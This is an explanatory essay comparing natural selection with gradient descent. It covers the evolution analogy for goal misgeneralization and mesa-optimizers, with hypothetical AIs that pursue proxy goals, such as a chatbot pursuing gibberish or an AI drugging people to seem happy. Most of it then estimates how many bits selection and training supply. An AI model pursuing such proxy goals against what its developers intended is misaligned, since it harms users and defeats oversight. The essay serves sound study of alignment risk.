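# Natural selection and gradient descent compared as sources of selection pressure on learned goals

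## The two processes and the argument that connects them

Natural selection is the change in a population's heritable traits that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. It repeatedly adjusts each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, an error score, on a sample of data. The two processes have little in common physically, but writers on AI safety connect them with an argument by analogy. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet most humans do not try to reproduce as much as they can. AI systems trained by gradient descent may likewise end up pursuing something other than what their training scored.

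### One cycle of each process

Genomes in a population of mice differ because copying errors introduce new variants and sexual reproduction reshuffles the old ones. A mouse's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves relative to other mice. It depends on whether the mouse survives and mates, and nobody computes it as a score. Selection changes the make-up of the population, not the genome of any individual mouse. If one mouse in ten carries a certain variant and carriers leave 5% more offspring than the rest, the variant's share in the next generation is 0.105/1.005, or about 10.4%, ignoring the complications of having two parents. After a hundred generations of the same advantage, it is about 94%. The gene variants persist, but whatever a mouse learned dies with it, because the genome specifies a learner, not what it learns.

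Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variation, and that the variation affects how many offspring an individual has. It "has no intention and strives toward no goal", as the textbook Macmillan's *Evolution* puts it, so talk of what evolution "wanted" is shorthand for what raised fitness.

Gradient descent usually works on a single network. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures a hilly landscape in total darkness, where the map coordinates are the parameters and the height is the loss. To find low ground, you put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Each step changes every parameter θᵢ to θᵢ − ε·∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θᵢ is its slope along that parameter, and ε is a small number called the learning rate. For a small enough ε, the loss must fall, by roughly ε times the sum of the squared slopes. For example,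 if the loss is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 0, the slope is −6, so a step with ε = 0.1 moves θ to 0.6 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. In a large network, each step updates billions of parameters at once. The ball may come to rest in a dip even though there is lower ground elsewhere.

Each step uses a different small random batch of examples, which shifts the landscape slightly under the ball. Hanada's example is a photo classifier whose training set includes several huskies on snow. The network could settle into a dip that corresponds to the rule "snow means dog", but in a batch without those photos the dip disappears and the ball rolls on. Each step overwrites the old parameters, and there is no population of competing parameter sets to select from.

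Developers of language models run this cycle with different scores. In pretraining, the score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the score is a reward for the model's own behaviour, usually given at the end of an episode (one complete attempt at a task).

### Scores and goals

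Natural selection favors traits that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effects on the reproduction of relatives. A grandmother can increase her fitness without having another child by looking after her grandchildren. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines people whose only motive is to maximize their fitness. Women past menopause would babysit until illness made them a net drain on the family's resources, and then kill themselves. Real grandmothers evidently babysit for reasons other than fitness.

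A learned goal is what a trained system or evolved animal steers towards, as distinct from the score by which it was selected. A child who watches where she puts her feet is trying to avoid a stubbed toe, not to improve her chances of having children in twenty years. Some products of selection have no goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. A designer chose its shape because it keeps water in, but the cap is not trying to do anything. The paper puts plants in the same class, as bundles of rules that selection has tuned.

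Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Soares's everyday example, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is food. A liking for sweet and fatty things led people's ancestors to eat well, and then people invented Oreos. "Competent" matters in the definition. The food industry is extremely good at supplying sweetness, so this is no failure of ability. ("Intended" is again shorthand where natural selection is concerned.)

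### The argument in six steps

A line of writing from 2019 to 2025 yields the following argument, though its authors stress different parts of it.

1. Throughout human ancestry, natural selection retained gene variants according to their effect on inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It acted on what organisms did and never directly on what they were after. Any goal that produced the right behaviour in ancestral surroundings therefore did equally well.
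3. The brains that came out of this pursue food, sex, company, comfort and much else. Hardly anyone pursues the spread of their genes.
4. Those pursuits went along with fitness in ancestral surroundings. When people gained the power to change their surroundings, the two came apart and people followed the pursuits, as with sucralose (a sweetener without calories) and contraception.
5. Gradient descent is similar in the relevant respect. It too adjusts the insides of a system according to a score on outward behaviour, in a limited range of situations.
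6. So a network trained towards a target may come to pursue something else, and the difference may show only when its situation or its abilities change.

Hubinger and colleagues supplied the vocabulary and the most careful version of step 2. They call the outer process the base optimizer and its score the base objective. If the base optimizer produces a system that itself searches for good actions, that system is a mesa-optimizer, with its own mesa-objective. The base optimizer picks the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, while the mesa-optimizer behaves in whatever way best serves its mesa-objective. The score therefore affects the inner goal only through behaviour. In one of their toy cases, a lamp turns on only if a button was pressed ten seconds earlier, and the score counts only whether the lamp is lit. A system that values pressing the button and one that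 values light will act identically, so they receive the same score.

They also explain why the inner goal might tend to be a proxy, something that correlates with the score: proxies take less reasoning to follow. To avoid stubbing her toe for the sake of fitness, a child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers her odds of reproducing decades later, whereas pain produces the same behaviour without that reasoning. Robin Hanson's *On Evolved Values* argues that selection should produce creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, but that they would behave this way only in the environments where the selection happened.

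In a footnote, the 2019 paper calls the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and says that its authors do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, makes the argument more confidently. He writes that training hard on an exact loss does not create a mind that pursues that loss. This is what happened in human evolution, "the only case we know about", and he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. His main reason is an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects it. A goal that agrees with the loss on every training case but departs from it elsewhere does not raise the training loss, so nothing corrects it. He concludes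 that capabilities will generalize further than alignment does. He adds that human behavior diverged from fitness in a quick burst of technology, long after humans took up farming.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known form in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. As the *IABIED Book Review* retells it, two aliens try to guess what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that natural selection rewards only fitness, so humans will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to conceive. The other, who turns out to be right, expects a jumble of drives that happened to go along with fitness, which humans will still value after they understand where the drives came from. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to delight its users and keep them subscribed, and ask what might replace delighted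 users for Mink as sucralose replaces sugar for humans. It might be strings of gibberish that no user typed during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) offers a less exotic possibility, an AI that drugs people so that they express happiness.

From here the book concludes that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Evolution is only part of its case. The book also holds that many of the complications between training and preferences are hard to spot and patch, and that some will emerge only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. Readers disagree about how much the analogy contributes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats it as the book's primary argument, and proposes that training a model for a task is closer to what a breeder does than to natural selection.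 The analogy is also used in teaching. Hanada presents human evolution to undergraduates as the "famous example" of a learned objective that departs from the training objective.

### Possible, likely, large

The word "may" in step 6 covers both the claim that a gap between score and goal is possible and the much stronger claim that the gap is likely, or large, in AI systems.

A single case is enough for the first. Humans, as described in steps 1 to 4, refute the rule that heavy enough selection for a score always produces a mind that pursues the score, however little a genome resembles a neural network. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* draws a conclusion of this strength, that a system that remains after a process weeds out failures might do what you want only while present circumstances last.

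The evolution analogy is no longer needed to show that training on a reward can produce a system that pursues something else. In a 2022 experiment recounted in the *IABIED Book Review*, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran capably to the end of the level but rarely picked up the coin. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, with some justification, that this kind of direct evidence about how trained systems generalize should now replace the analogy. Little dispute remains that such a mismatch is possible. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist disproves the idea that training on a reward yields a system that pursues the reward, and the optimist agrees that it was a dumb idea.

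Any claim about likelihood, however, depends entirely on step 5, and the sample is a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for someone who starts with no opinion about how often an event occurs, turns one occurrence in one trial into a probability of two thirds for the next trial. That is well short of near certainty, and it applies only if the second trial is of the same kind as the first. If gradient descent differs from natural selection in ways that affect goals, the human case is weaker evidence, and we need other grounds for estimating the probability.

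Size is a separate question from likelihood, and even the human half of the comparison is open to challenge here, because many people do want children. *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, replies by imagining a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevents every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about children and family but hardly at all about genes. This claim is about what people value, so it can hold even in a century when they leave many descendants. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* argues instead that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection", because natural selection in its broadest sense is not about genes in particular.

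The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also objects to step 1 on the grounds that fitness is just whatever got selected. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for "fitness", and by that standard natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Described this way, humans look much more like creatures that want what they were trained for. The redescription is fair, but a developer has one particular target in mind, and still has a problem if the system turns out to pursue something else that training happened to reward.

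Both camps accept that the two processes differ, but they draw opposite conclusions. Critics surveyed in the *IABIED Book Review* argue that gradient descent gives developers much finer control over a system's motives than natural selection had over ours. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* anticipated this objection and answered that human evolution, the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence, should outweigh such reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, that the differences make training less likely to reproduce even the honesty and friendship that evolved in humans.

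Four differences matter most for the comparison:

- Natural selection can add only a limited amount of information to a genome in each generation, measured in bits (one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities), whereas each batch of data in gradient descent can alter every parameter of a network.
- The number of lives on which natural selection acted differs from the number of text samples and RL episodes that go into training a model.
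- Credit assignment, which means working out which genes, parameters or actions were responsible for a result, rests in natural selection on how many descendants whole organisms leave, and in gradient descent on a separately calculated slope for each parameter.
- Natural selection changes a genome, from which a brain then grows and learns, whereas gradient descent sets the parameters of the working network directly.

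## How many bits natural selection can add to a genome in a generation

A species' surplus of offspring limits how much natural selection it can undergo in a generation. Biologists have tried since 1961 to express this limit in bits. Their estimates range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, so how natural selection compares with gradient descent as a source of information depends largely on which estimate is used.

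### The simple bound

Suppose each pair of mice has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size. On average, 2 of the 16 survive to breed, or one in eight. Going from eight possibilities to one takes three halvings, so selection has supplied 3 bits. Yudkowsky (2007) uses this example to introduce the limit on bits gained per generation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

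If each pair of mice has 16 offspring and an average of two survive, the share of the population with a certain combination of variants can grow at most eightfold in a generation, even if mice with that combination take every surviving place. A combination that one mouse in eight carries could spread to the whole population in one generation, while one that a single mouse in 4,096 carries would need at least four. Since 4,096 is 2¹², that is 12 bits in four generations, or 3 bits per generation. With n offspring per pair, the limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation, so four offspring allow 1 bit and a thousand allow only about 9.

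Real selection adds less information than this limit allows. If an owl catches mice regardless of their genes, those deaths add no information, however many mice it eats. The limit also applies to the gene pool as a whole, so all the variants under selection, whichever organ they affect, share the same few bits per generation.

### Haldane, Kimura and Worden

In a 1957 paper, reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for one genetic variant to replace another. He imagined a rare, formerly harmful variant that becomes useful after a sudden change in the environment, such as smoke pollution.

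Let q be the share of the old variant and k its disadvantage. In each generation a fraction kq of the population dies because of the old variant, and q falls by about kq(1 − q). Adding up the deaths over all generations gives

D = ∫ kq dt = ∫ dq/(1 − q) = −ln p₀,

where p₀ is the new variant's share at the start. The strength of selection, k, has dropped out. Weak selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally longer. For a species with one copy of each gene and a p₀ of one in 10,000, D is 9.2, meaning that the deaths add up to 9.2 times the population. For species with two copies of each gene, such as mice and people, Haldane got totals that were usually between 10 and 100, and he took 30 as representative.

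Haldane suggested a limit of one substitution per 300 generations, according to an abstract by the biologist Leonard Nunney that The Panda's Thumb's *Nunney* (2008) reproduces. This is how long a substitution takes if it requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size and 10% of each generation dies selectively. Haldane did not convert the limit to bits, but taking a variant from his typical starting share of 1 in 20,000 to the whole population is worth about 14 bits, or roughly 0.05 bits per generation.

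According to Kimura and Crow's *Natural selection and gene substitution*, William Feller pointed out that Haldane had neglected how the population itself changes as the variant spreads, and that the true cost of selection may be much smaller than Haldane's estimate.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura defined the information in a genome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He showed that this information grows in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. He used a load of 0.199, which he derived from a theoretical principle rather than from observation. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits since the start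 of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

Robert Worden wanted a limit that would hold despite the complications of real populations, especially sexual reproduction. He published one in 1995, then restated and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measures genetic information in the phenotype, meaning the bodies and behaviour of a species, rather than in its DNA. By this measure, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg, also adds a bit.

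Worden's ceiling is the same as the simple bound, log₂(n/2), and he argued that it holds with sexual reproduction and in finite, uneven populations. He concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous. The ceiling applies only to long-run averages, so gains over a few generations can exceed it. For example, if moles had lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain the information for a whole organ in a few generations.

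### The 25-megabyte genome

Selection also has to preserve what a genome already holds, because copying errors damage it in every generation. When Yudkowsky tried in 2007 to calculate how much information mammals can preserve, he used 1 bit per generation as a rough figure. Many mammals have more than four young, which would allow a higher figure, but selection is far from perfectly efficient.

Yudkowsky's second premise was the rule "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier immediately causes one death, and so does a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000, because it will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills anyone. By this rule, every meaningful base, or letter of DNA, takes the same amount of selection to protect, however little it matters. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation. A genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases therefore picks up about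 one harmful error each time it is copied, and Yudkowsky argued that 1 bit of selection could not remove more than that. At 2 bits per base and 8 bits per byte, 10⁸ bases make 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so about 97% of it would have to be junk. In the comments he added that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into the same 25 megabytes.

He then wrote a simulation to verify the argument, but the results did not support it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, whose genomes mixed their parents' at random, and the better half of the children survived. With an error rate of 0.1 per site, the argument predicts that selection can maintain about 10 bits, but the simulated population maintained about 20.

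Wei Dai, one of the commenters, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a population of 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each. As he varied the error rate m from 0.03 to 0.14, the number of sites that selection could keep correct was proportional to 1/m², not 1/m. At an error rate of 0.005, around 947 of the 1,000 sites stayed correct, compared with the limit of about 200 implied by "one mutation, one death".

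According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the mistake is to overlook that one death can remove many harmful mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry the most. If the average individual carries M harmful mutations and mating is random, individuals typically differ from that average by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by something like √M. With a mutation rate of m per site, a genome of G sites gains Gm new mutations per generation, so it stays in balance when Gm is about √M. If M is a fixed fraction of G, then G is proportional to 1/m². This depends on recombination, which keeps producing some offspring with unusually many mutations and others with unusually few.

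Chris Watkins, a computer scientist, derived the same law mathematically. His *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008) describes a thought experiment in which Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding wild fruit flies in her cell. On an agreed day she releases them, and Bob catches one, sequences its genome and decodes the message. The most information Alice can send is also the most that selection can put into a fly. Bob gets only one fly because each member of a species has to carry the information for building that kind of creature.

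Watkins found that with sexual reproduction the capacity grows as 1/μ², where μ is the error rate per site. Without sex it grows only as log N/μ, where N is the population size. Alice does best by spreading her message over a genome so long that each site is only slightly more likely than chance to hold the variant she favours. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had noted that a genome could escape the 25-megabyte limit with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can repair damage. He and Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had never produced such codes. Watkins argues that long sexual genomes are, in a sense, codes of this kind.

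For an error rate μ of 10⁻⁸, 1/μ² is 10¹⁶, more than a million times the length of the human genome. This number is not realistic for mammals either. Watkins's model lets each child draw its genes from the entire parent population instead of two parents, and the law holds only for populations larger than about 1/(4μ), or 25 million here. The ancestral human population was probably far smaller. Still, the argument for a 25-megabyte limit no longer holds, and Yudkowsky withdrew it in a note on the essay.

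He kept the wider claim that evolution adds information slowly. He wrote that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and that a dog does not seem more complex than a dinosaur. These are reasonable points about how much information species have accumulated, but they don't show how much selection could add under good conditions.

### Recombination and the square root of G

The physicist David MacKay claimed in 1999 that sex greatly raises the speed limit on evolution. In his model, as described in Worden's 2022 paper, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If parents recombine their genomes, it gains on the order of √G bits,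 which would be about 10,000 for a genome with 10⁸ bits.

The √G comes from the standard deviation of the number of good bits in a genome. In a random genome each bit is good with probability one half, so this number averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2. With 10,000 bits, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 5,040 good bits. Recombination then recreates most of the spread among the children, so the next round of selection can add nearly as many good bits again.

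A genome can gain 40 good bits, however, without gaining 40 bits of information. Wei Dai illustrated the difference with a puzzle in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. A student has to answer 100 true-or-false questions about which she knows nothing, and a friend with the answer key can send her a single bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer throughout, it rises to about 54. One bit can add about four correct answers because she does not know which of her answers are correct.

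By the same accounting, the first generation in MacKay's model gains only about half a bit of information, even though it has 40 more good sites. Later generations gain more, because the information grows with the square of the distance from a random genome. In a large population, selection can turn nearly all 10,000 sites good in about 200 to 250 generations, which is 10,000 bits by any definition and an average of 40 to 50 bits per generation. So MacKay's √G holds up as an average over a long run of steady selection, if his model of fitness is right.

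Worden thinks MacKay's model is absurd. He says MacKay never properly defines information, since only someone who already knew which bits were good could measure it. But he mainly objects to the assumption that fitness is a sum. A protein's effect depends on how it folds, which is not a sum of contributions from separate DNA bases. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes. He argues that many details have to fit together in an eye or a brain, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

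This objection fails where genes multiply fitness by small factors instead of adding to it, because the same individuals still come out in the fitter half, and selection in MacKay's model depends only on that ranking. The objection is stronger for factors of zero, where a feature does nothing until all its parts are present. Selection then cannot add the parts one at a time, and recombination will often break up a good set.

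Worden also works through the example of an innovation, such as a new sense organ, that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in 10¹², so he splits the innovation into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck. At a 2% advantage, this group takes roughly 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. The rate is this low because the stages come one after another. If they could spread independently, recombination would let all ten spread at once, along with many other improvements elsewhere in the body. How much of an animal's fitness comes from long chains of dependent steps rather than small separate improvements is an empirical question outside the scope of both models.

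Simulations in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, by Elisheva Cohen and co-authors, also show that populations evolve much faster when their members exchange genes. The simulations again assume that fitness is a sum of separate contributions from each site in the genome, so they do not rebut Worden's argument.

### Information as departure from neutral evolution

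A more general treatment comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They begin with the definition that Worden found missing. Imagine running the same population's history many times with selection and many times without. The runs without selection differ because of random mutation and genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies and is stronger in small populations. Selection makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be, and the information is the size of that difference:

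D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ its probability without. Suppose that a site has two variants, each equally likely without selection. If selection makes one of them certain, D is 1 bit. If selection only raises its probability to 90%, D is about 0.53 bits.

The definition applies to the make-up of the whole population, to the genome of a randomly chosen member, and to that member's body and behaviour. Selection cannot put more information into an animal's traits than into its genome, or more into the genome than into the population, so a limit on the total information at the population level also limits the other two.

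Hledík and colleagues measure how hard selection is working by the cost

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the share of each genotype in the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. In the example with 16 offspring, a favoured eighth of the population does all the breeding, so w is 8 for that eighth and 0 for the rest. C is then ⅛ × 8 × 3, or 3 bits, the same as the simple bound. When differences in fitness are small, C is approximately V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness.

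Their theorem is that the information gained in one generation satisfies

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

N is the population size and ⟨C⟩ is the expected cost in that generation. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on the choice of both parents. Producing N offspring requires drawing a parent kN times, and C measures how strongly selection biases each draw. The new limit is C bits per draw, whereas Kimura and Worden had in effect allowed C bits per generation for the whole population.

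The theorem does not require fitness to be a sum, so Worden's main objection to MacKay does not apply to it. How close a population can get to the limit does depend on the details, and strong selection falls far short. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If only its carrier is allowed to breed, it takes over at once, which adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But C is also 6.6, so selection has added one bit per unit of C. Most of that selection went into making the takeover immediate, which does not affect the final result. Very weak selection slightly shifts the odds of the final result and can add up to N bits per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues say that this is why earlier calculations, which left out chance, produced such low limits. An appendix to Hledík (2024), *Genetic information and biological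 optimization*, discusses how drift leads to violations of Worden's 1995 bound.

Each weakly selected site holds very little information, so selection is efficient only when it acts on a great many sites. Height, for example, depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and genetic surveys suggest that such traits are common.

The same contrast appears when selection only has to maintain information against mutation. Under weak selection, a single site with two variants, the better of which has an advantage s, holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, and the cost of selection is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Both grow with the square of s, so their ratio stays at N/μ bits per unit of cost. As selection gets stronger, the information levels off at 1 bit, the site's maximum, while the cost continues to rise. The ratio falls to about ln 2/μ, roughly N times lower than under weak selection. The old rule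 of 1/μ holds in this regime.

A fuller formula for the number of bits that weak selection can maintain per unit of cost is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)], where N is the population size and μ is the error rate. In very large populations it becomes 1/(4μ²), which is Watkins's inverse-square law. For a population of 10,000 and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, it gives about 10¹² bits. Even at a cost of 0.01, selection could in theory maintain more than the 6 billion bits that fit into the human genome. Hledík and colleagues therefore expect genome size, or something else outside the formula, to set the limit first.

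They tested the idea with a simulated population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites that recombined freely. Each good variant raised fitness by 1%. The genomes started out random, with about 500 good variants each. Selection at each site was so weak that drift nearly overwhelmed it. Once the population had settled down, a typical site held only 0.088 bits, meaning it had the good variant about two times in three. That comes to 88 bits over 1,000 sites, and about 670 good variants in a typical genome, far more than chance would produce. Selection amounting to 0.0012 bits per generation was enough to maintain those 88 bits. At the rate that applies under strong selection, the same amount would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

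The simulation is a favourable case, because its sites act independently and its environment never changes. In further runs with 10,000 sites, populations without recombination held less information at any given cost. Populations under strong selection also held less, because good variants were lost when they were in the same genomes as bad ones.

### A ceiling for a population of 10,000

The theorem can be applied to a population of roughly human proportions. The relevant N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of genetic drift as the real one. For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume about 10,000. Take two selected parents per child and a variance in relative fitness of 0.1. Then:

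- C ≈ 0.1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.072 bits
- kN⟨C⟩ ≈ 2 × 10,000 × 0.072 ≈ 1,440 bits per generation

This is about 1,400 times Yudkowsky's 1 bit and about 5,000 times Kimura's 0.29. Hledík and colleagues give a similar example in which a cost of 0.03 allows 600 bits per generation, enough for selection to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They add that this probably did not happen, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and some reversed direction when conditions changed.

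The variance of 0.1 is realistic for wild animals, judging by the largest study so far. *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) used long-term records of 249,430 individuals from 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. From each animal's lifetime number of offspring and its relatedness to others, it estimated the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is the part of the variation in breeding success that parents pass on to their young. The median across populations was 0.100. The average was 0.185, with a 95% credible interval from 0.088 to 0.303, and estimates for individual populations ranged from 0.003 to 0.497. With N kept at 10,000, a variance of 0.003 would lower the ceiling to about 43 bits, and one of 0.185 would raise it to about 2,700.

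Estimates of the genetic variance in fitness are uncertain. Those made before Bonnet and colleagues' study, from 16 populations of plants and animals, had a median of only 0.0225. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* reports low or zero estimates for common terns, though there was too little data to make them precise. Bonnet and colleagues studied no human populations, and nobody can measure this variance among people's ancestors over the past million years.

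The same study found that, on average, only about 3% of the variation in breeding success was heritable. The rest came from luck, weather, maternal effects and other non-heritable causes. This suggests that little of the mortality in nature is selective, so a calculation based on the number of young that die, like the one with 16 offspring, greatly overestimates the effect of selection.

### Upkeep and the brain's share

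A species can incur the full cost of selection without gaining any information. In the models of Hledík and colleagues, the cost stays above zero even after the population has settled down, because selection must keep removing new mutations. Field data suggest the same. A variance of 0.1 means that selection alone should raise average fitness by about 10% per generation, which would make a population grow exponentially if it continued. Bonnet and colleagues saw no such growth in any of their 19 populations, so mutation, immigrants with less suitable genes, or a worsening environment must have cancelled the gains. Some of this selection may have added new information as conditions changed, but much of it only offset these losses. The 1,440 bits are therefore an upper limit that assumes no selection is used to maintain existing information, and the real rate is lower by an unknown factor.

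The information that selection adds to the genome is spread over the whole body, including immune defences, digestion, fur and bones, so only part of it goes to the brain. Worden supposes, for illustration, that the nervous system gets a tenth of a bit per generation. Over some 100 million generations of animals with brains, that makes 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. Motivation would account for only part of this, since the brain also handles vision, movement and memory.

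The uncertainty is greatest for distinctively human traits. The human brain expanded rapidly over about 2 million years, or some 80,000 generations of 25 years each. At Worden's rate of a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added 8,000 bits to the brain's design, about a kilobyte. At a tenth of the 1,440-bit ceiling, it could have added more than 11 million bits. Worden concludes from the low rate that the human brain is essentially a primate brain with more circuits, not different ones. If so, human drives must mostly be inherited from ancestors who could not have understood what a gene is. This may be true, but the speed limit does not establish it, because the higher ceiling leaves room for much new design. On present evidence, a shortage of bits also cannot explain why people do not want above all to spread their genes, because nobody has shown that such a desire would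 take more information to specify than selection had available.

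## How many samples and bits go into training a network

The information a network receives about its task is at most the number of samples times the bits per sample, where a sample is a token in pretraining and an episode in RL. Natural selection's ceiling of 1,440 bits per generation for a population of 10,000 has the same form, with draws in place of samples. A large pretraining run supplies trillions of tokens with a few bits each, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5 million RL episodes with at most one bit each. By this measure, RL resembles natural selection more than it resembles pretraining, so whether gradient descent takes in more information than evolution did depends on the stage of training.

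### Every token carries a signal

For each token in the training text, the network predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text so far is "two cups of" and the network gives "flour" a probability of one quarter, the loss is 2 bits if the next token is "flour". If the next token is "gravel", with a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 20 bits. Because the training text provides the correct token, and not just feedback on whether a guess was right, gradient descent can raise the probability of "flour" and lower the probabilities of the alternatives in one step. A page of 500 tokens provides 500 such corrections.

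The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the size of these corrections in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so specifying one token takes about 16 bits before the network has learned anything about them. This falls to about 11 bits once the network has learned how common each token is. Context lowers it further, to about 3 bits for most of the training run by Ord's estimate.

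The network can learn only part of those 3 bits from an average token, because some of the loss comes from text that no reader could predict, such as the digits after "my phone number is".

Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is 4.5 × 10¹³ bits, or more than 5 terabytes.

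### How much a network can store

A network with 8 billion parameters cannot store 5 terabytes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much networks can store by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. No string contained information about another, so the networks could not generalise and could only memorise the strings. After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to write down each string with the help of the network's predictions. If a string takes 104 bits instead of 704, the network has stored 600 bits about it.

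The networks had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each was trained for a million steps. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount of data they stored levelled off at a maximum, which was higher for networks with more parameters. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the maximum was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across all sizes, the maximum averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit parameters and 3.8 for 32-bit parameters, so most of the bits in a parameter do not store data.

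Some other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used made-up facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a different family of networks and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2 bits per parameter for a small set of parameters added to a pretrained model, and treats this as a lower bound because training was short. The figure from Morris and colleagues is also a lower bound, since gradient descent does not always find the best parameters.

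At 3.6 bits per parameter, the round figure that Morris and colleagues use, the 8-billion-parameter Llama could hold 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about one bit for every 1,500 in its training text. A network of this size therefore has to discard or compress nearly all the information available in pretraining. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the capacity experiments was 400 times smaller than Llama, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

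Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text. The networks first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they began to do better on text they had never seen, perhaps because a network without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

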